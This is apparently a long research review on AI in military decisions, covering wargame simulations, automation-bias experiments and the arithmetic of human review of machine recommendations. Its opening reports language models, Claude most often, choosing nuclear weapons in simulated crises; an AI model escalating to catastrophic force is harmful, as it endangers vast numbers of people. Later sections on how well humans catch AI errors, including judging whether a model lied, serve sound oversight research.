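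Ranking the models by win rate treats a victory as equally good whether or not it took nuclear weapons. Claude won most often, with 8 of 12 games against the other models, but it also used nuclear weapons most often. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained and lost every time to the other two. Whether Claude or GPT-5.2 showed better judgement depends on how much a victory won with nuclear weapons is worth.

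These results should be compared with those of experts playing Payne's game under the same instructions, as Lamparth and colleagues had experts do with their own game. The real record, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, is not a fair comparison. Payne describes the states as fictional and the victory conditions as artificial, and the scenarios pushed players towards risk. In one, an aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude's stated reasons for escalating included that instruction. People may also use weapons in a game that they would never use in office.

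### Would machines be steadier without fear and anger?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could behave better in battle than soldiers do, because fear and anger would not distort their decisions. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop, and one who has just lost a friend may want revenge. A robot that has no need to protect itself could wait until it was sure. Arkin did not claim that robots would be perfect, and he had in mind machines with the laws of war programmed into them as explicit rules.

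Language models did not behave steadily in Payne's simulations. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, changes to a written scenario altered the model's behaviour about as drastically as panic might alter a person's. Payne also mentions research suggesting that models can pick up emotional biases from human language, so a model trained on thousands of accounts of revenge may recommend revenge without being angry.

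Fear can also hold people back. Payne suggests that the models may have crossed the nuclear threshold so readily because they lack the dread that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical work on early American attempts to replace human players in wargames with computer models, which led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons. But Payne also suggests that people may have avoided nuclear war more through luck than dread. Eighty years is a short record, and we would not be here to study it if a crisis had ended in nuclear war.

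Arkin's claim and Payne's suggestion could both be true, because they concern people in different positions. A soldier at a checkpoint who fears for his life has a reason to fire early, while a president who fears nuclear war has a reason to wait. Evidence about simulated presidents therefore does little to refute a claim about soldiers, and we could infer little from a robot's good behaviour at a checkpoint about how software would advise a president.

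The advantage Arkin describes depends on who is in danger as well as on who decides. A drone pilot far from the battlefield can wait as long as a robot can, since the pilot won't die if the car contains a bomb. The pilot may still be angry, or afraid for the troops on the ground. But comparing a robot with a frightened soldier credits the software with a benefit that comes from distance, which a person can also have.

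## Do operators trust machines too much or too little?

An officer who reviews a machine's recommendations can improve on them only by rejecting bad ones, and the gain disappears if the officer also rejects too many good ones. Legal and ethical scholars mostly worry that officers will approve whatever the machine recommends. In some experiments people did roughly that, but in others the machine hardly influenced them, or soldiers trusted it less than they trusted a human analyst.

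### How trust goes wrong

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of error it causes. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on wrong output, such as firing at a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. An operator makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, such as not checking a treeline where the software has marked nothing.

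Several things can cause such errors. Attention is limited, so a busy operator may read the label instead of studying the image. Operators may also lack time to check. If comparing a flagged house with other intelligence takes five minutes and a new flag arrives every minute, one officer can check only a fifth of the flags. People may credit a machine with abilities its designers never gave it, or defer to it as they would to a superior. They may also take less care when they can share the blame. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment to test whether people shift blame onto the machine when a mistake could be fatal.

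More accurate software can make the bias worse, since an operator who almost never sees a mistake has little reason to keep looking for one. In a 2016 review in a medical informatics journal, cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

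The better software may still be the safer choice, as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose one program is wrong in 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and its wary operators follow a fifth of the wrong ones, so 20 errors get through. A better program is wrong in 10, but its operators have stopped checking and follow nine of them. The army then moves to a new region, and distribution shift makes both programs wrong in 300 of 1,000. The wary operators now let 60 errors through and the complacent ones 270, unless something alerts them to the change.

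Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that people distrust a system more once it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. If someone who is right 85% of the time abandons software that is right 95% of the time because of one memorable mistake, they will make three times as many errors as the software would have.

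Operators have trusted machines both too much and too little, with fatal consequences. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 partly to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues say the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification before shooting down an airliner in 1988. Correcting one fault does not automatically correct the other, and the same operator could trust a machine too much about vehicles and too little about people.

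### Advice that nobody can check

People deferred to machines most when they could not check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

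To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike, and explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. The robot introduced itself as fallible. It did not actually process the photographs, and it disagreed with participants in half the rounds regardless of who was right.

| | Laboratory | Online |
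|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed, participants also tended to go against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, doing so in 61.9% of laboratory rounds and 66.7% of online rounds.

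The large fall in accuracy occurred only in rounds where the robot disagreed. Almost nobody changed their answer when it agreed, so accuracy over the whole mission fell about half as much, by roughly nine percentage points in the laboratory and twelve online.

Even so, giving in was a bad policy. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a correct one. The students' first answers were right about 72% of the time, so about 72% of the robot's objections were mistaken. A student who never gave in would have been right about 72% of the time, and one who always gave in would have been right about 28% of the time.

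Whether the participants were being unreasonable is less clear. Suppose someone thinks she has a 60% chance of being right and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that she is right when they disagree is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%,

so on those beliefs she should switch. People in the online experiment did rate the robot more highly than themselves, at 3.78 out of 5 for ability at the task against 2.85. Their mistake was to believe in the robot's competence.

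Participants had little chance to correct that belief, because nobody told them which answers were right. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred a fault because the robot disagreed with them half the time. But a robot that was right 80% of the time would have agreed with a typical student in about 63% of rounds, or between seven and eight of the twelve. Participants saw it agree in six, and few people would notice the difference.

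The researchers also tested what made the robot persuasive. Participants who considered it more intelligent deferred to it more often, which suggests that they trusted its competence rather than merely obeying it. The robot's physical presence made no difference. A talking humanoid on a screen changed people's minds in 67.9% of disagreements, and a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box did so in 65.1%. Military software usually looks more like the text box, but these results suggest that a plain interface does little to make a machine less persuasive.

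In the laboratory, participants who switched had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm. This is awkward for the argument that people should decide because they handle uncertainty better than machines, since these participants relied more on the machine when they were less sure of their own judgement.

### Advice that people can check

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment could often verify the answer themselves. The researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. A careful person could still match the visible features against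 a guide in the easier rounds, but one feature was completely hidden in some of the harder ones.

In most rounds, participants received advice after answering and could then change their answers. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In about one in nine rounds, also chosen at random, participants got no advice and no chance to revise.

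People's knowledge and experience of AI affected how often they changed their answers after receiving its advice. The predicted rate was 20% for those with the least, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better-judged reliance among those who know a lot.

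The curve alone cannot establish this, because people should change their answers when the advice is right. A separate result gives their interpretation some support. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were in the right direction, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. It makes sense for people who are bad at the task to rely on an adviser, if the adviser is better at it than they are.

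Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, they looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
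| Modelled chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The second and third rows measure the same behaviour with different denominators. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the rounds in the first row, including those in which the AI was right. The statistical model uses only the rounds with wrong advice, which were about half the total, so its percentages are about twice as high. They are the better guide to what happens when a machine makes a mistake.

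Even those percentages are lower than Holbrook and colleagues' 58% and 67%, but the latter count only rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the aircraft task, some people had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it, so they had no answer to change. If participants were right as often as during practice (52% of the time for the public and 77% for the cadets), the public gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one roughly 35% of the time, and the cadets roughly 11%. These estimates are rough because people may have done better or worse under time pressure. They still suggest that participants resisted wrong advice more often when they could check it.

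The last row is harder to interpret. If half the advice was right, the public received correct advice in about 796 rounds, and 718 rejections would be 90% of them. A rate that high makes sense only if the count includes rounds in which people kept a first answer that already matched the AI's. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The measure therefore does not show that cadets and civilians rejected nearly half the good advice they were offered.

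In Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' experiments, labels had no measurable effect. Trainee officers in Australia watched 20-second clips of a person approaching a friendly soldier with either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. An on-screen label, styled like the output of real recognition software, was correct, incorrect or absent. The labels made no difference to 54 cadets who saw clear footage. The researchers suspected that the images were too easy, so they blurred the footage for another 27 cadets. They still found no significant effect, though a sample that small could miss a modest one.

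The researchers conclude that the cadets trusted their own eyes in simple situations, but the cadets often misjudged what they saw. In the researchers' model of the clear footage, when a man in uniform was incorrectly labelled, a cadet had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the man held a rifle, but only a 32% chance if he held an unusually shaped camera. Cadets would therefore have shot the man with the camera about two times in three. Correct labels did not measurably improve their decisions, and cadets who chose wrongly were mostly still confident they were right.

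Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. The design made wrong labels as common as correct ones, so the labels deserved little trust and this reaction was not necessarily algorithm aversion. The machine advice in the drone and aircraft tasks was also right no more often than chance. People who ignored all of it would have lost nothing on average, unless their own judgements were worse than chance. We may therefore learn little from how often people rejected this advice about how they would treat a system that is right 95% of the time.

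### A machine's word against an analyst's

*Black Box Warfare*, the largest experiment with serving soldiers, examined whether people treat a recommendation differently when it comes from a machine. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published it in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They built a close replica of a decision-support system that an army uses for targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in full in *AI for Military Support*, they tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

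*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias, which Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming without testing. He also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

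The experiment is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendations, but weaker evidence that they would reject the bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers approve 80% of strikes recommended by analysts and 70% of identical strikes recommended by software. They are averse to the software by this measure, yet they still approve most of its recommendations. If they approve its bad recommendations as readily as its good ones, their lower approval rate protects some civilians but is not evidence of better judgement.

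Preferring the analyst isn't necessarily a mistake either. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that, before running the study, the team thought decision makers might favour human assessments because of AI's limitations and gaps in accountability. An officer might consider the software just as accurate and still want a recommendation that somebody will answer for. That officer would have a reason to be cautious about a strike without underestimating the software.

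The civilians in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still being tested, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human. They may have thought that a partly trained algorithm was better than a partly trained person.

### Why the experiments disagree

The two studies seem to conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues found that people trusted a machine far more than its random answers warranted, but their experiment had no human adviser. The Israeli team found that soldiers trusted a machine less than a human. Both results would hold if people over-trusted the machine and over-trusted human analysts even more.

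Whether people could check the advice probably explains more. Holbrook's participants were trying to recall a symbol that had been visible for two thirds of a second, so the robot's opinion was the only new information they could get. In the aircraft task, participants could compare the wing shape with a guide. The Australian cadets watched the whole scene and could also notice when the labels were wrong. Deference was lowest in the Australian experiments and highest in Holbrook's, which fits this explanation.

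Time pressure explains the results less well. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked after the photograph reappeared, and they deferred the most. But extra time helps only if someone can use it to find new information. The Australian cadets had time to watch the person approach, and some complained that the clips felt slow. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspect that cadets in a greater hurry would have relied more on the labels.

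High stakes do not reliably make people sceptical either. Holbrook's participants had just seen pictures of children whom a mistake could kill, and most still gave in to the machine. The Israeli results, however, fit what researchers on algorithm aversion often expect, which is that people become more cautious about machines as the stakes rise. In both studies, people hesitated over advice to use force. Holbrook's participants were less likely to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. If operators in the field behave the same way, they would resist some false recommendations to strike, but would be easier to talk out of a justified strike. This reluctance may not apply when people think they can see the threat for themselves, as the Australian cadets who shot the man with the camera suggest.

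The participants also differed in training and experience. The Israelis were military personnel, the Americans and Australians were cadets, and Holbrook's were students and members of the public. Researchers have not given all these groups the same task, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the participants and how much from the design of the experiments.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to create a routine. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session about 20. An officer who has approved a system's recommendations every day for months may have stopped expecting errors, as Lyell and Coiera's review would suggest, or may have seen enough of them to become sceptical. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how reliance changes over a campaign. Because the adviser nearly always gave an opinion, they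 also barely test errors of omission, in which an operator misses something the system failed to mark, such as an ambulance.

Explanations based on the operator's psychology can also leave out the role of orders. If an army's procedures tell officers to accept every target above a certain score, an officer who does so is following orders. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias, since the fault lies with whoever set the procedure. Georgia Tech (2026) argues that lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias in Israel's use of the Lavender targeting system in Gaza.

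### Can training and explanations improve trust?

The West Point results are the most encouraging evidence for training. The cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice. Dislike of AI doesn't explain this, since the cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and to expect benefits from it, though they also worried more about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, whereas civilians tended to agree.

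Cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had reportedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Civilians changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds, respectively. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and an operator should trust a tested system more. In the experiment, however, the tested advisers were no more accurate than the others. Relying on such assurances protects people well only if the assurances are true. A system that passed its tests in one region may be used in another with the same assurance, even though the assurance no longer applies there.

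It is also uncertain whether training made the difference. West Point selects its cadets, so attendance was not random. The cadets all studied in the United States and answered in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians' practice score of 52% was about what guessing would produce, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and for AI knowledge and experience. Neither factor had a significant effect of its own, so the model does not show which part of the cadets' background helped.

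Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the study, said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the result suggests training could work, but that cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military. A stronger test would randomly assign soldiers to a course, then measure months later how often they accepted right and wrong advice.

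Such a test should compare courses of different lengths. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers on its advice. The survey compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. But if learning has the same effect, a short course could make recruits rely on AI more before they know enough to recognise its mistakes.

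Feedback on real errors might help operators more than general knowledge of AI. Holbrook's participants never learned when the robot was wrong and kept trusting it, whereas the Australian participants saw the labels fail and stopped trusting them. Trainers could show operators a realistic mixture of successes and failures, so that they learn how often the system errs and on what kind of target. But an exercise with far more failures than occur in the field could teach operators to ignore a useful machine. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest setting the AI's accuracy at 80% in future experiments.

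Explanations can increase trust, but that is an improvement only if the machine is reliable. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information closed the gap between the machine and the human analysts, and the researchers say it encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. To show that it also improved decisions, a study would have to include some wrong recommendations and check whether the explanations helped people spot them. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

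What a system's explanation contains can affect whether an operator catches its errors. Suppose a system recommends a man as a target because his phone was at three militia meetings. An operator who sees this can ask whether he still has the phone, a question that a score of 90% alone would not prompt. But if he sold the phone last month, listing all three meetings makes the error more convincing. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that analysts and commanders must understand how a model arrived at both the target and its score. It also argues that they should corroborate the identification with another kind of intelligence, such as a human source, unless the model is nearly certain, and ideally even then. An informant who saw the man yesterday could report that he no longer has the phone.

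Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such interventions reduced over-reliance on AI. They suggest requiring time for deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Their own experiment suggests that committing to an answer first is not enough. Every participant gave an answer and a confidence rating before the robot spoke, and most abandoned their answer when the robot disagreed. An operator who writes down an independent assessment also needs a way to find out who is right when the machine disagrees.

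## When does a human check improve a machine's decision?

Pairing a person with a machine can improve decisions in two senses. Augmentation means that an officer with software does better than the officer alone, and synergy means that the pair does better than either the officer or the software alone. An army that has already decided to keep a person in charge, for legal or moral reasons, might care only about augmentation. But according to the argument from human competence, a person makes the machine's decisions better, and testing that claim requires comparing the pair with the machine alone.

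Two tasks show how much the choice of comparison matters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study in which people spotted fake hotel reviews and classified photographs of birds with an AI that was equally accurate at both tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
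| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people at both tasks. With the birds, people and the AI together also did better than either alone, but with the reviews, letting people make the final decision gave results four percentage points worse than the AI alone.

### How good do overrides have to be?

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A person reviews every answer and can reverse it. The person reverses a share *h* of the wrong answers, which makes them right, and a share *f* of the right answers, which makes them wrong. The overall effect is

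change in accuracy = *e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*,

so the check helps only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a machine errs 5% of the time, and a human reviewer reverses 40% of its errors and 3% of its correct answers. On average, in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 errors but also reverses 28.5 of the 950 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%. The reviewer is about 13 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, but still lowers accuracy because the machine gives 19 right answers for every wrong one.

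Now suppose distribution shift raises the machine's error rate to 30%, while the reviewer's two shares stay the same. The reviewer corrects 120 of 300 errors and spoils 21 of 700 correct answers, so accuracy rises by 9.9 points, from 70% to 79.9%. The break-even error rate, above which review improves accuracy, is *f*/(*f* + *h*), or about 7% for this reviewer. The same reviewer could therefore reduce accuracy in familiar conditions and greatly improve it in unfamiliar ones, if the two shares do stay the same.

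Some recent experiments make it possible to work out these shares. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was right most of the time. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 harder items, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted. Some groups had no help, some saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and others worked through a list of subtasks that Google's Gemini had mostly filled in.

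The table compares people's final answers with those of the model alone. That model is Sonnet in the second and third rows and Gemini in the last.

| Reviewers | Machine's error rate | Errors corrected (*h*) | Right answers spoiled (*f*) | Change in accuracy | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues: people questioning the model | 25% | 38% | 18% | −4 points | 32% |
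| Shi and colleagues: no help | 35% | 37% | 24% | −2.8 points | 39% |
| Shi and colleagues: three candidate answers | 35% | 21% | 16% | −3.6 points | 44% |
| Shi and colleagues: subtasks | 37% | 22% | 11% | +1.1 points | 33% |

Only the last group improved on the machine, and only slightly, although these machines were wrong at least a quarter of the time. Reviewers who distinguish this poorly between right and wrong decisions would make a machine with a 5% error rate much less accurate. Experts can do better, as in *EduPanel* (2026), where experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly doubted 10% of its correct outputs. At those rates, a check on yes-or-no decisions would reduce errors overall once the machine was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

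People who had help from a model also made different mistakes. With three candidate answers, people wrongly changed fewer of Sonnet's right answers but corrected far fewer of its wrong ones. Unaided groups recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the groups that had help. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of different conditions does not establish that the help caused the difference. An army that judged such a tool by overall accuracy could still miss a fall in the number of dangerous errors its officers caught.

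Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced together what it told them, or both. In another 20, the model gave them the right answer this time. Showing participants arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

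Counts like these are rare outside the laboratory. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors and language models, there is no known published breakdown of how often the doctor, the model, both or neither was right on a hospital's own cases. Such a count for a targeting system would also require a record of who each flagged person turned out to be.

### When the reviewer can only cancel strikes

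An officer may be able to cancel a strike that the machine recommends but not order one that it has missed. The two errors also have different costs. As before, let *B* be the gain from striking a fighter and *C* the harm of striking a civilian. If a share *p* of the recommended strikes would hit civilians, the check adds value when

*p* × *h* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*.

If *p* is 5%, the reviewer is the same as before and *C* is four times *B*, the left side is 0.08*B* and the right side is 0.0285*B*. The check is then worthwhile even though it makes the decisions less accurate. But if letting a missile through to a ship is four times as bad as firing at the wrong object, the same reviewer does more harm than good.

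The two crowds from the earlier example show what this comparison leaves out. The sensor scanned 1,000 men. The table gives the total value of striking everyone it flagged, and the total if a reviewer first cancels 40% of the strikes on civilians and 3% of those on fighters.

| Fighters in the crowd | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Value without a check | Value with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
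| 20 | 19 | 49 | −177*B* | −99*B* |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | +30*B* | +88*B* |

In the first crowd, the reviewer prevents about 20 strikes on civilians, but the system is still far worse than not striking at all. Most of the improvement comes from cancelling strikes, regardless of which ones. Cancelling 40% of them at random would have gained 71*B*, compared with the reviewer's 78*B*, because almost any cancelled strike is a gain when most targets are civilians. In the second crowd, random cancellation would lose 12*B*, so the reviewer's gain of 58*B* reflects an ability to tell fighters from civilians. But the reviewer can do nothing about the ten fighters the sensor never flagged.

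### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI alone.

The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Losses were typical in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and approving or rejecting a strike is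 that kind of task.

Because of this split, the third premise of the argument for human decision depends heavily on the second. In the 2024 comparison of soldiers with Maven, the soldiers recognised tanks more often, so they would probably improve its decisions. In the Air Force's planning experiments, the best software did far better than the human planners, and a planner with final authority over its plans might well have made them worse.

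Those experiments mostly predate modern language models, but newer ones have found similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI that updates itself as studies appear. AI agents find the papers, screen them and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35. Only 171 of the results could be used to measure synergy, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Even when those experiments show that the AI helped its user, they can't show whether the user improved on what the AI would have done alone.

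AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were, and when it explained its answers. Results on both measures were also better when the person and the machine handled different parts of the work. These patterns are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

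The 2024 review found no benefit from explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined its 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers during the task. Synergy was −0.31 when participants had explanations without this feedback and 0.30 when they had both, though the uncertainty around the second figure includes zero. No study had randomly assigned the feedback, so something else could explain the difference. But if feedback is what makes explanations useful, the pooled results may underestimate synergy for operators who learn how their decisions turned out, and be about right for those who never do.

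### Mistakes in common

A reviewer can correct a machine's errors only if the reviewer does not make the same ones. Suppose that a person and a machine are each wrong 20% of the time. The share of cases in which both are wrong is

0.2 × 0.2 + *r* × 0.16,

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 4% of cases, and a perfect referee who always chose the right answer when there was one could raise accuracy by 16 points. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, which would leave room for 9.4 points. Between Sonnet and Gemini it was 0.60, which would leave 6.4. This is real evidence for having a person check a machine, since a second model would share more of the first one's mistakes.

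In practice, there is no perfect referee to choose between a person's answer and a machine's when they disagree, so the choice usually depends on how confident each one is. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proves, within a standard model of confidence, that if their errors are correlated strongly enough, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. Above that limit, most disagreements are cases in which both are close to guessing. In 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers, those with error correlation below the limit gained 4.2 points on average, while those above it had no measurable gain. The proof does not cover people who discuss a case or gather new evidence, so an officer who sends a drone for a second look could still do better.

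Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and reviewers. Even when they chose the best rule for each after seeing the results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, take up a problem closer to severe uncertainty, in which nobody knows how reliable the machine is. They ask when someone can be sure that using its output will beat ignoring it, so the gain they have in mind is augmentation. If the machine's reliability is known, any new information it provides can help. If only a minimum is known, then in their basic model a simple adjustment of the person's own estimate is sure to help only if

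γ < δ × *n*.

Here γ is the most that the person's and the machine's errors could vary together, δ is the least that the machine's output could vary with the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If the errors are unrelated or tend to cancel, γ is zero or negative and the condition always holds. But when an expert's estimates contain little noise, *n* is small, and even a modest overlap in errors removes the guarantee.

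Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of GPT-5 models and those of human forecasters on ForecastBench. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong. In predictions of social-science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian reduced the ForecastBench correlation to 0.50 but barely improved the combined forecasts.

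### Unfamiliar cases

The most hopeful part of the override example was the reviewer's performance after a distribution shift. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people help after such a shift. They suspected that earlier experiments had been unfair to people by testing the AI only on cases like those in its training data.

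The researchers used three tasks. Two involved predictions about criminal defendants, based on datasets called ICPSR and COMPAS. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In the third, they inferred a person's profession from a short biography. To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers left part of the range out of the AI's training data, so a program trained only on older defendants, for example, could then be tested on younger ones. For each task, 1,296 people recruited online judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, with no time limit. One group had no help. The other five saw explanations of the AI's predictions during their own training, and three of those groups also saw explanations during the test. Some participants could change a defendant's details to see how the prediction changed.

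| Task | AI alone, familiar | People alone, familiar | AI alone, unfamiliar | People alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR) | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Professions | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

On familiar cases, people did significantly worse than the AI in every task, with or without its help. On unfamiliar cases the gap shrank, and in the ICPSR task people were sometimes slightly ahead, but never by a statistically significant margin. When judging defendants, both people and the AI were less accurate on unfamiliar cases, and the gap shrank because the AI's accuracy fell further, leaving both only a little better than a coin toss.

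The reviewer's shares also changed. In the ICPSR task, people disagreed with the AI's wrong predictions more often when the case was unfamiliar, so *h* rose. But every group that had seen the AI's explanations also disagreed more often with its right predictions, so *f* rose as well. In the COMPAS task, *h* rose clearly in only three of the six groups, and two of those groups could not see the AI's predictions during the test. In the profession task, people who had the AI's help showed no clear rise in *h*, and the gap shrank mainly because they rejected fewer of the AI's right answers.

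These results give some support to the idea that people notice when a machine faces cases it handles badly. They don't show that a reviewer can make up for the machine's failure, as the reviewer in the example did by gaining 9.9 points. Interactive explanations did not help people resist wrong predictions, although participants in the defendant tasks found them useful.

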